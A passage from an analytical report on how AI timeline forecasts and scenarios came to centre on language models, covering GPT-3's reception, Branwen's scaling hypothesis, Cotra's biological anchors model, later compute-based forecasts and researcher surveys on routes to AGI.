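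Other abilities grew more smoothly. GPT-3 scored 86% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can follow a whole passage well enough to supply its last word. The previous best was 68%. Examples in the prompt raised the largest model's accuracy by 10% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20%, so the ability to use examples depended on model size. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a survey of AI progress, notes that GPT-2 had mostly lacked the ability to do new tasks from a few examples. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge quiz, GPT-3 scored 71% from memory and beat a specially trained system that could look things up.

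GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks. It was right 49% of the time when asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, which is no better than chance. On a hard test of whether one statement follows from another, the smaller models all scored at chance level and only the largest showed any sign of improvement. GPT-3 scored 47% to 58% on reading questions from school English exams, while specialised systems scored at least 90%. None of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word.

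Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling text prediction alone was "likely to hit limits", and suggested adding images, reinforcement learning and goals learned from people. Developers later added all three. A scenario writer who read the paper in 2020 had no reason to expect that developers would only build bigger copies of GPT-3.

### The first reception

GPT-3 didn't immediately persuade people that scaling was the way to AGI. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen recalls that the paper came out "to no fanfare" and was generally considered disappointing.

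In the post *GPT-3*, subtitled "a disappointing paper", the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) complained that GPT-3 was simply a bigger GPT-2, and that OpenAI had spent the paper chasing moderate scores on standard tests. nostalgebraist was not sceptical of language models and had built a bot on GPT-2. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, GPT-3 scored 72, against 89 for the best specialised system. nostalgebraist was more impressed by an experiment in which GPT-3 had to use made-up words in a sentence. It succeeded every time, but OpenAI had tried only a handful of words.

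Branwen's "consensus" may be too strong, since he was proved right and so has some incentive to remember being alone. One reader who replied to *GPT-3* on the forum LessWrong, for example, disagreed with much of the post and admitted to still being "hyped". But opinion clearly changed once OpenAI let outsiders try the model. Within half a year, according to Branwen, its output had been impressing people for months and the paper had won a best-paper award. Researchers at a workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came from scale alone, and several expected the trend to continue. nostalgebraist later stood by most of the criticism but admitted to being "blindsided" by the public release, having assumed that nobody would use prompts as a practical technique.

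Branwen thought in 2020 that the other leading laboratories had also missed the importance of scaling. In Branwen's account, DeepMind expected to reach AGI by working out the mammalian brain's algorithms module by module, perhaps over another decade or two. Branwen was an outsider, but if this account is right, one of the world's richest laboratories was still pursuing something close to the brain-like route when GPT-3 appeared. By 2022, Branwen listed DeepMind among the organisations prioritising scaling.

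The people who took GPT-3 most seriously in mid-2020 were therefore dissenters, at least among researchers, so herding is a poor explanation for their views. It may still explain why others came to agree with them later.

### Branwen's argument

Branwen set out the dissenters' case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2020 that has been updated several times since. The case can be broken into five premises.

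1. Human writing depends on logic, cause and effect, and what people know about one another. A model that predicted text as well as a person could, in every situation, would need something equivalent to that knowledge.
2. Models learn the easy patterns first. Random guessing costs 8 bits per character, and learning letter frequencies cuts this to about 5. Spelling brings it to 3 or 4, and associations between words to below 3. Always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" might save less than 0.02 bits. People reach about 0.7, and much of what still separates a good model from a person is reasoning, such as remembering that a character has died.
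3. With enough varied data, learning a rule becomes easier than memorising cases. A network can store thousands of sums, but it can't store every sum on the internet. Eventually the simplest way to predict the answers is to add.
4. The curve hadn't bent. GPT-3's loss fell roughly as the scaling laws predicted, and the model learned to use examples in its prompt although nobody had designed it to.
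5. Much bigger models were affordable. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at around $5 million and thought a model with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little for a government or a large company.

Branwen concluded that the "strong scaling hypothesis" was probably right. The hypothesis is that once researchers have a design that scales, ever larger networks will develop ever more sophisticated behaviour, because that is the easiest way to do well on all their data and tasks.

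The first three premises show that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but not that one could be trained in practice. Branwen made this criticism too, writing that the argument had always felt "too much like a magic trick". Training might need more text than exists, or models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. Branwen had suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that scaling beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify, but justifiably changed position when GPT-3 went well past that size without a noticeable slowdown.

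Branwen's essay says GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure appears to be in bits and the second in nats, the unit that Kaplan's team used. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about a quarter, close to the 30% that the power law gives. Branwen estimates that a thousand times more computation would cut the loss by another 28% or so, and asks what abilities that might bring. The correction strengthens his case, because that fall would be proportionally at least as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

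The hypothesis applies to neural networks generally, not just language models. Branwen's evidence includes Go programs, a robot hand trained in simulation, and image generators, all of which improved with scale. An agent raised in a simulated world would fit the hypothesis just as well, and Branwen described GPT as "a big part" of the picture rather than all of it. Scaling made large networks of many kinds look promising, but language models were the easiest to scale because the internet already contained an enormous variety of problems in written form. Mikolov's team would have had to build a sufficiently hard world for their agent.

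### Does a lower loss make a model smarter?

nostalgebraist developed a more careful objection the following year. Signing as nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger accepted that loss would keep falling with more data and computation, that it might fall until only true randomness was left, and that a model which understood every pattern in text would have a large share of human abilities. The disagreement was about speed. Perhaps most of what we call intelligence lies in the last tiny sliver of loss. If a noticeably smarter model needs ten times the computation, scaling matters a great deal, but if it needs 10¹⁰⁰ times, the argument is true and useless.

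Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already noticeably smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that anyone had measured this properly. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had been trained further on the task. Either prompting failed to bring out most of GPT-3's ability, or its much larger size had added very little.

Bigger models might also score better only because they are better at guessing what the tester wants. Another blogger, janus, found that when GPT-3 translated French badly without examples, it often hadn't attempted a translation at all. The examples showed it which task to do rather than teaching it French. This is a good objection to the translation results but a weaker one for unscrambling words. GPT-3 could rarely do that without examples, and it had probably never seen such artificial puzzles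 in training.

The post predicted that larger models would automate routine language work but remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it". Some of this was already in doubt when the post appeared in November 2021. The post had expected gradual improvement almost everywhere, but in an added note, nostalgebraist conceded that some abilities had jumped suddenly at around 100 billion parameters in early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

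The objection has failed as a forecast, since systems built on language models now reason through long problems in mathematics and programming. It has held up better as a criticism of the argument that lower loss would lead to reasoning. A growing share of recent progress has come from post-training and computation at the time of use, neither of which Kaplan's curves measure, so the systems' success doesn't show that lower loss alone would have produced this ability.

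### What scenario writers gained

GPT-3 gave scenario writers such as Kokotajlo a working system to describe. They could extend the curve from the scaling laws and use trends in the price of computation to put dates on points along it.

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* combined GPT-3's results with Kaplan's scaling laws. It plotted the eight GPT-3 models' test scores against their loss, used the laws to estimate the loss of larger models, and extended the scores along straight lines and S-shaped curves. It then estimated the computation and money each larger model would need and checked whether enough text existed to train it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held a little under a trillion words, and Google's scanned books perhaps four trillion more. The post also connected its results to a draft of Ajeya Cotra's model for forecasting transformative AI. It still predicted that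 a model that beat all these tests would be much worse than people at many important tasks.

No other route offered all three. Brain emulation had a roadmap, but nobody had yet emulated a mammal whose behaviour a writer could describe. Game-playing agents worked and improved with more computation, but improvement at Go gave little indication of when an agent could do office work. Evolution had produced human intelligence, but a single precedent gave writers no trend to extrapolate. Nobody could say when brain-like learning would arrive, because it depended on an undiscovered idea.

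GPT-3 also made it harder to imagine Drexler's network of services as separately trained programs. According to the same post, scaling up a single model trained on everything is already in tension with that picture. If one model can translate, answer quiz questions and write simple code, a company has less reason to build a different system for each task.

Scenario writers had some real evidence for focusing on language models. The scaling laws had predicted GPT-3's loss well beyond the model sizes Kaplan's team tested, and no rival theory of AI progress had a comparable success. But a route can be unlikely even if it is easy to write about, and adding a date makes a scenario more vivid whether or not the trend behind it will continue.

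### What the curves leave out

The main curve in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al., 2020) compares small and large Transformers. It is evidence that a bigger language model will predict text better, but not that a language model will reach AGI before an agent or a brain emulation, because the graph includes neither.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained one rival design on the same data, the LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that reads text in order and carries forward a running summary. LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers did, but fell behind on later ones, where prediction depends on remembering more of the earlier text. Branwen thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, only less efficiently. Even if he was right, extending the LSTM curve would have given a forecaster later dates than extending the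 Transformer curve. A future design could have a better curve still, but nobody can plot it until someone has built the first few models.

The step from loss to abilities is also uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether better prediction would bring better results on useful tasks, and warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. GPT-3's arithmetic was an example, because the loss curve did not show that three-digit addition would appear between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Kaplan and colleagues also had no solid theory of why the scaling laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them. A scenario in which AI does a researcher's job in a particular year must also assume which abilities come with which loss.

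The success of language models also made people less likely to draw curves for other routes. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen dismissed years of work on automated search for network designs, a close relative of the evolutionary route, as a waste of computation compared with enlarging a standard model. Branwen was still optimistic in the long run about training AI on recordings of brain activity, but thought existing methods worked so well that they "suck all the oxygen out of more exotic data".

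## How compute-based timeline models treat other routes

To get a date from a scaling curve, a forecaster has to estimate how much computation it would take to train advanced AI and when somebody could afford that much. The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a project could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would transform the economy if people ran many copies of it. Cotra told Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast that "transformative" meant making economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

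The calculation compares two quantities in FLOP, the single arithmetic operations that some lawmakers have since used to decide which AI models to regulate. Let *R* be the computation needed with the methods of 2020, *A* the gain from better algorithms since then, *S* the largest budget for one training run, and *E* the FLOP that a dollar buys. A project can afford the model in year *t* if

*R* / *A*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) × *E*(*t*)

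Cotra was very uncertain about *R*, so she gave it a wide probability distribution. The probability for a given year is the share of that distribution that falls within what a project could afford by then.

### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took the human brain as the best available evidence of how much computation general intelligence requires. Her central estimate was that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumed an AI model would need ten times as much, because human designs are usually worse than evolution's, and that it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

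The compute needed for training also depends on the number of examples and the length of each one. Extrapolating from scaling laws such as Kaplan's gave roughly 10¹³ examples. Cotra called the length the effective horizon, meaning how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It is about a second for predicting the next word but might be years for learning a profession. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She therefore split the estimate into short, medium and long horizons, and added three estimates based on other biological comparisons.

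| Anchor | What it compares training to | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
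| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Some of these anchors are very rough. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a tiny worm (10⁴ FLOP a second), and multiplied their combined computing power by the 10¹⁶ seconds since neurons appeared. She weighted each anchor by how likely she judged it to give the smallest sufficient amount of compute.

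### One date, worked through

The medium-horizon anchor had the largest weight, and a simplified calculation shows how it leads to a date. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy four times as much by 2025. She also expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion by then, enough for 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 75 million times more, or about 26 doublings.

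From 2025, three trends close the gap:

- Prices halve every 2.5 years, which contributes 0.4 doublings a year.
- Budgets double every 2.5 years, which contributes another 0.4.
- Better algorithms halve the requirement every two years, which contributes 0.5.

At 1.3 doublings a year, 26 doublings take 20 years, so the model becomes affordable in 2045. By then the budget is $256 billion, a dollar buys 10²⁰ FLOP, and algorithms have improved a thousandfold.

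In Cotra's own spreadsheet, each trend flattens as it nears a limit, which makes the dates later. Algorithms can improve at most a thousandfold under this anchor, and a training run can cost no more than 1% of the largest economy's output. The spreadsheet also covers the whole distribution. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, summarised the results in 2022 as a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

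In the simplified version, if training needs only a tenth of the computation, the date is only about two and a half years earlier.

### Where another route can enter

Compute-based models can represent another route as a different amount of computation. Cotra would count an anchor as correct if any training run succeeded with an amount of computation typical of that anchor, whatever the system looked like. An agent raised in a simulated world would qualify. Her evidence included game-playing agents as well as language models, and the scaling relation she used could apply to either.

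The lifetime anchor resembles the brain-like route. Cotra thought it might hold if researchers could design a large model that learned as efficiently as a baby, perhaps by building in some of a baby's starting abilities, much as Brenden Lake and his colleagues had proposed. The evolution anchor similarly estimates the compute needed for something like Clune's evolutionary route, although Cotra was not recommending it as a method.

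Cotra clearly had language models in mind, though the report isn't simply a forecast about them. In one example, a company trains a model on internet text, trains it further on customer service calls, and then improves it with reinforcement learning from people's ratings. This is a good outline of how OpenAI made ChatGPT more than two years later. When Filan asked what she was forecasting, Cotra described one trained model "like GPT-3 or something like that", with copies used everywhere.

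Other routes can also enter the model as better algorithms. Cotra distinguished steady improvement from a breakthrough that makes a previously impossible task feasible. An idea that cut the medium-horizon compute requirement a thousandfold, on top of the progress she already expected, would bring the forecast date forward by about eight years, to 2037. But she capped the total gain from algorithms, with caps ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for the evolution anchor.

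Those limits leave little room for Steven Byrnes's scenario, in which somebody discovers a learning algorithm that reaches human level on one gaming graphics card. A card that did 10¹⁴ operations a second for a year would perform about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a thirtieth of what AlphaStar used. Cotra gave almost no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷ FLOP, because a company would probably have already built a system that needed so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution. The argument is good for methods that researchers knew in 2020, but it doesn't apply to a method nobody has thought of. Cotra acknowledged that requirements might eventually fall below AlphaStar's. Even so, a 100-fold improvement only lowers the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁸ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

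The last place other routes could enter the model is the 10% probability that all the anchors are too low. For that case, Cotra assumed that nobody would develop transformative AI this century, an assumption she called "somewhat conservative". If neural networks failed even with as much computation as evolution used, and a laboratory emulated a human brain in 2070, the calculation would count this as a century without transformative AI. The spreadsheet lets a user shrink the 10% over time to allow for breakthroughs, but only by moving probability back to the six anchors.

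Emulation doesn't fit naturally into any of these timeline models, because it doesn't involve training a model from scratch and its hardest step may be scanning the brain, which depends on microscopes and can't be measured in FLOP. Human enhancement doesn't fit either. Cotra accounted for alternatives mainly by adjusting the result. She told Filan that hand-written programs, or several specialised models working together, might have transformative effects before any single model did, which was a reason to expect an earlier date. According to Epoch AI, she also thought the calculation gave distant years too low a probability, because by then researchers would probably have found paths that didn't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020.

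### Why a new route becomes a new date

All of these adjustments produce a probability for each year. If one company trained a language model with 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and another used the same amount to train an agent in a simulated world, the calculation would give 2045 for both. But the second company wouldn't need an internet's worth of text, its agent might show little sign of intelligence until late in training, and methods for reading a language model's written reasoning might be useless on it.

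With the lifetime anchor, the simplified calculation gives about 2029, because the compute requirement is much lower. That is 16 years earlier than the medium-horizon date, but the output doesn't show that the 2029 machine would also be very different. It would learn from a small amount of experience, so a company might be able to train many versions cheaply, each on different experience.

Cotra wanted to know when transformative AI might arrive because Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on AI risk and how soon. For that purpose, it makes sense to convert every possibility to the same unit and combine them. The combination is much less helpful to scenario writers, who can't tell a story about the weighted average of a machine that learns like a baby and a rerun of evolution. If they start from Cotra's median, they still have to choose a machine, and GPT-3 was the obvious choice.

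### Forecasters who disagreed about the date

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people, 80 of them "superforecasters" with strong records of prediction, answered questions about threats to humanity. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's spreadsheet. About thirty superforecasters had answered each of the relevant questions.

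| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training budget | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for budgets to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The new inputs moved the median from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because the projected budgets grew so slowly. By 2023 the largest training run had cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024, but far less than Cotra's figure for 2025.

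The superforecasters' inputs explain only part of the disagreement. With those inputs, the spreadsheet gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when the institute asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. They presumably rejected something in the structure of the calculation or in Cotra's estimate of *R*, which the tournament hadn't asked about. The institute also used a demanding definition of transformative AI, which required the world economy to grow by more than 15% in a single year. The superforecasters' median for AGI by 2070 was higher, at 13%.

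The teams' written reasons, which Hadshar quotes, show how easily forecasters can treat another route as just an input to the model. One team said a new research paradigm might make training cheaper and so reduce spending. Another thought developers might shift to modular systems, training many small parts and coordinating them to get increasingly powerful results, which is close to Drexler's network of services. In Cotra's framework, however, smaller budgets for individual training runs push the predicted arrival of transformative AI later. A forecaster who expected a network of modest models to succeed early would therefore have produced a later date by answering the budget question honestly.

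### How later models changed the calculation

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a model of AI "takeoff" in 2023 that extended Cotra's. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 review on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the main addition was a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. This moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Such a model can represent a new kind of system as faster growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. *AI 2027* also treats new paradigms as products of the existing route.

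Epoch AI's "Direct Approach" model, also from 2023, dropped the biological comparisons. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model estimated the compute requirement from the scaling laws of neural networks and, with its default inputs, gave a median of 2036. Scaling laws are better evidence about neural networks than estimates of prehistoric worm populations, but the change also removed the lifetime and evolution anchors, which had given some weight to something like the brain-like and evolutionary routes.

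The *AI 2027* team now maintains the AI Futures Model, which it revised in mid-2026. The model forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team still measures progress in effective compute. It estimates how much an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating one of three trends: the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, the leading company's revenue, or "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

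*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) includes a simple version of the uplift forecast. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast, and that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast puts the Automated Coder around spring 2028.

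All three trends come from products built on language models. Cotra asked how much computation any trainable system might need, whereas the AI Futures team asks how far the existing products have to go. This is sensible if the goal is less than two years away, and the team can check its inputs every few months, which nobody could do with the evolution anchor. But the update includes no separate term for another route. The forecasters adjust the results by hand for limitations they may have missed. One of them thought the model's figure of nearly 90% by January 2035 was too confident and reduced it to 80%. The remaining 20% could include futures in which language models fall short and something else eventually succeeds, but nobody on the team says what that would be.

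The team has begun to doubt the unit as well. The update calls treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "increasingly fraught", and points out that effective compute is meaningless without a separate measure of ability. To say that a new algorithm is worth ten times the computation, a researcher needs a test on which the old and new systems can reach the same score. This is possible for two language models but would be much harder for a language model and a brain-like system that has just started learning, because the new system might fail every test for months and then overtake the language model on all of them.

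### Yudkowsky's objection and what happened next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, attacked Cotra's approach in an essay titled "Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works". He didn't trust the anchors, and he expected new paradigms to make the calculation obsolete. Alexander compared such a change to the invention of the aeroplane. An engineer couldn't build one in 1900 but could in 1920, and nobody could have described the difference as steady progress in efficiency. *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's first essay on the dispute at Astral Codex Ten, reports that Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did and had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

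Yudkowsky also argued that 2050 was too late an estimate whether or not deep learning succeeded quickly. If it did, AI would arrive before then. If it didn't, many clever people would spend the intervening decades looking for something better and would probably find it. This argument didn't require him to name the new paradigm.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that much of this criticism was aimed at assumptions about how people would develop transformative AI that the report explicitly didn't make. He defended a more modest use of the method in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Epoch AI explains in its summary that training one giant model is an unusually brute-force approach, so the date estimated for it is a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI will arrive. A better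 paradigm would only make the date earlier.

This is a good defence of the forecast, provided the brute-force approach works at all, but it gives scenario writers very little help. If the date is a bound because some unknown route might come first, the calculation doesn't describe the futures in which that happens, and those are among the ones people most need to prepare for.

By 2026, Alexander had found no break of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. The scaling laws had mostly held. He did see a "kink" around 2024, when developers began giving models much more computation at the time of use, but he didn't think it was a new paradigm. Deep learning was paying off quickly, so the first half of Yudkowsky's either-or argument had turned out to be right.

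Cotra's dates were wrong because effective compute grew faster than she expected. She and Davidson had forecast growth of about 3.6-fold a year. In a 2025 review of Davidson's model, John Crox used Epoch's data to put the actual figure at 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold growth in physical computation and a threefold gain from algorithms. The actual rate was about 2.97 times the expected one, so after five years developers had roughly 230 times (2.97⁵) as much effective compute as the forecast implied.

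Most of the gap between expected and actual growth came from algorithms, which Cotra and Davidson had expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by 200% a year. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65. Faster growth in physical computation accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the median date moved to 2030.

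Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers couldn't directly optimise for something nobody had built. nostalgebraist, the blogger who had been disappointed by GPT-3, noticed at the time that this evidence was thin.

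In a compute-based model, a new method also has to count as algorithmic progress if it isn't one of the anchors. This makes Alexander's verdict harder to assess, because researchers who count every successful idea as a multiple of computation will find rapid algorithmic progress and few changes of paradigm, almost whatever happens. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 could be counted as either. But Alexander is right on the larger point. The leading systems are still on the language-model route, and the forecast failed because progress on its own route was faster than expected.

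### Did the models narrow scenarios?

Cotra's report partly recorded a choice others had already made. It grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, who helped lead the work on GPT-3 at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano, who had argued in 2016 for planning around existing techniques. Karnofsky had written, also in 2016, that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Cotra told Filan that before she did the research, Open Philanthropy had been "interim betting" on a plausible chance of AI within 10 to 20 years.

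Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that the report had probably had a major effect on the views of many AI safety researchers, and had anecdotal evidence that people were already using its results in AI governance. Karnofsky called the method the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines, meaning the biggest apart from deferring to people he trusted. However, these statements concern dates, and people can hold a belief about dates without turning it into a scenario.

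Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, provides the most direct link. In an online discussion, he recalled changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Asked whether he had chosen inputs to fit his intuition, he said he thought the model had changed his intuition, but that it was hard to be sure. Another participant denied that his later models built on Cotra's at all. If his memory is right, Cotra's framework helped persuade him that AI was close, but only after he had replaced her numbers.

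Cotra also wrote a scenario. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she described how AI might take over and placed transformative AI plausibly 15 to 30 years away, or between 2037 and 2052. That range includes both of her published medians.

Cotra told Filan that if transformative AI had a considerable chance of arriving within 10 to 20 years, Open Philanthropy could be more "opinionated" in its grants, because it would have a good chance of knowing which institutions would build the AI and even which architectures they would use. If transformative AI were at least 40 years away, she thought the organisation should put more into broad, slow work such as education, and talk to people whose children might become AI researchers. A forecast of 2030 therefore gives people a reason to plan for today's companies and designs, even if the calculation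 behind it covers many kinds of system.

Yet Cotra's own forecast can't be why scenarios dropped other routes. Her median date of 2050 left decades for somebody to develop a brain scanner or discover a new learning algorithm, and it was no reason to set a story in 2027. Dates too early for slower routes came later, when forecasters put the measured growth of effective compute into the same kind of model. By then, most of the scenarios compared earlier in this report were already about language models, starting with Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021.

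Since then, scenarios have begun to influence the forecasts. The AI Futures team estimates that events have moved at 70 to 90% of the pace described in *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo uses that pace as further evidence for when the Automated Coder will arrive. He was struck by how well it agreed with the three extrapolated trends. But the scenario and the trends all describe the same companies improving the same kind of product, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether another route might get there first.

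## What surveys of researchers say about the routes

Scenario writers are a small group, and many of them know one another. Surveys reach far more people, so they might show whether AI researchers in general also came to expect a single route. But most surveys ask when advanced AI will arrive, and the few that ask how people will build it offer different answer choices to different kinds of people.

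### Seventeen options in 2012

The widest list of routes comes from a poll that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They invited 549 people and got 170 answers. They asked which "research approaches" might contribute most to a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of the 17 options.

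| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures that combine several abilities | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Systems with bodies | 34.9% |
| A method currently unknown to anyone | 32.5% |
| Brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% |
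| Systems based on logic | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

The other five options ranged from 23.7% for some other known method down to 2.6% for Bayesian nets. No approach reached 50%. Almost a third of respondents thought an important contribution might come from something nobody had invented yet.

However, ticking an option such as evolution meant only that it might help. The shares for all 17 options add up to about 474%, so the average respondent ticked nearly five. The list also has no option for language models, and it mixes routes, such as brain emulation, with ingredients that several routes would need, such as faster hardware. Someone who foresaw GPT-3 in 2012 would presumably have ticked neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware, and at most 35.5% of respondents can have ticked all three.

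Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on their list of approaches, which they called "an eclectic mix". They put the question first partly to make people think about what such a machine would involve before naming a date. They also wanted to see whether people who favoured a particular approach expected a different date, and found no relevant correlation.

### Who believed in brain emulation

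The 170 answers came from four groups: 72 from people at two AGI conferences, 43 from people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 from members of the Greek AI association, and 29 from the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The groups didn't differ significantly on any approach except brain emulation, which 46% of the AGI conference attendees and none of the most-cited authors ticked.

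About 33 AGI attendees chose emulation, roughly two-thirds of everyone who did. Both AGI conferences took place in Oxford in December 2012. Müller and Bostrom, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, organised one and hosted the other. Of the attendees, 65% replied to the survey, compared with 29% of the most-cited authors and 10% of the Greek association. The overall figure of 29.0% for emulation therefore mostly reflects how many people from one community answered.

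None of the 29 respondents ticked emulation. The sample is small, but if one in ten of the most-cited authors had favoured emulation, the chance of that result would be about 5%. Support was probably below one in ten, unless the 71 who didn't reply had very different views.

Earlier votes, which Müller and Bostrom also published, point the same way. They were taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought, 45 of 89 respondents said it would take a century or more, or would never happen. If researchers expected brain science to move that slowly, it isn't surprising that few of them saw the brain as something to copy, though supporters of emulation would reply that copying a brain doesn't require understanding how it thinks.

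When scenario writers dropped emulation after 2020, they therefore moved closer to mainstream researchers, who had never taken much interest in it. Dropping the other approaches did not bring them closer, because cognitive science, neuroscience and evolutionary methods had support in all four groups. With so few respondents, though, only a large difference between groups would have been statistically significant. The early variety in research opinion was much more widespread than the early variety in scenarios, which owed a lot to one institute in Oxford.

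### What the 76% doubted

The best-known recent survey result seems to contradict the scenarios directly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people for a report by 24 experienced researchers on the future of the field. Of those asked, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

Some of the press coverage narrowed the question to language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that the 76% doubted that scaling large language models would lead to human-level intelligence, and The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, also mentioned only language models. AAAI's wording covers every current approach, including robots that learn in simulation and programs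 that learn by playing games, so someone who doubts them all isn't predicting that one of them will overtake language models.

Respondents can doubt that scaling is enough without expecting another route. One might think language models also need a better memory and a way to keep learning after release, another might expect a different kind of system to reach AGI first, and a third might think AGI is centuries away. All three would have given the same answer, but only the second thinks scenario writers have picked the wrong route.

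*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on how AI might go beyond human level, separates these possibilities better than the survey did. It defines the current paradigm as training large Transformers on human-generated data, then fine-tuning them into models with fixed parameters. If large research communities already pursue a topic with the biggest models, the paper calls it an "evolution" of this paradigm, and it says some of these evolutions will be necessary for human-level AGI. A true paradigm shift might instead mean starting with reinforcement learning, or moving to hardware that imitates neurons.

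Anyone who agreed with that paper could have been among the 76% in AAAI's survey and still expected language models to reach AGI first. Much as RAND did, the paper mentions some possible paradigm shifts but concentrates on evolutions, because paradigm shifts are hard to predict.

The 76% probably represents fewer people than the coverage implied. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported it as 76% of 475 respondents, but AAAI let respondents choose which themes to answer questions on. Just over 55% of them, or about 260 people, answered the questions on reasoning, and 31%, or about 150, answered those on embodied AI (systems with physical bodies). If the share who answered the AGI questions was between these two, the 76% amounts to between about 110 and 200 people.

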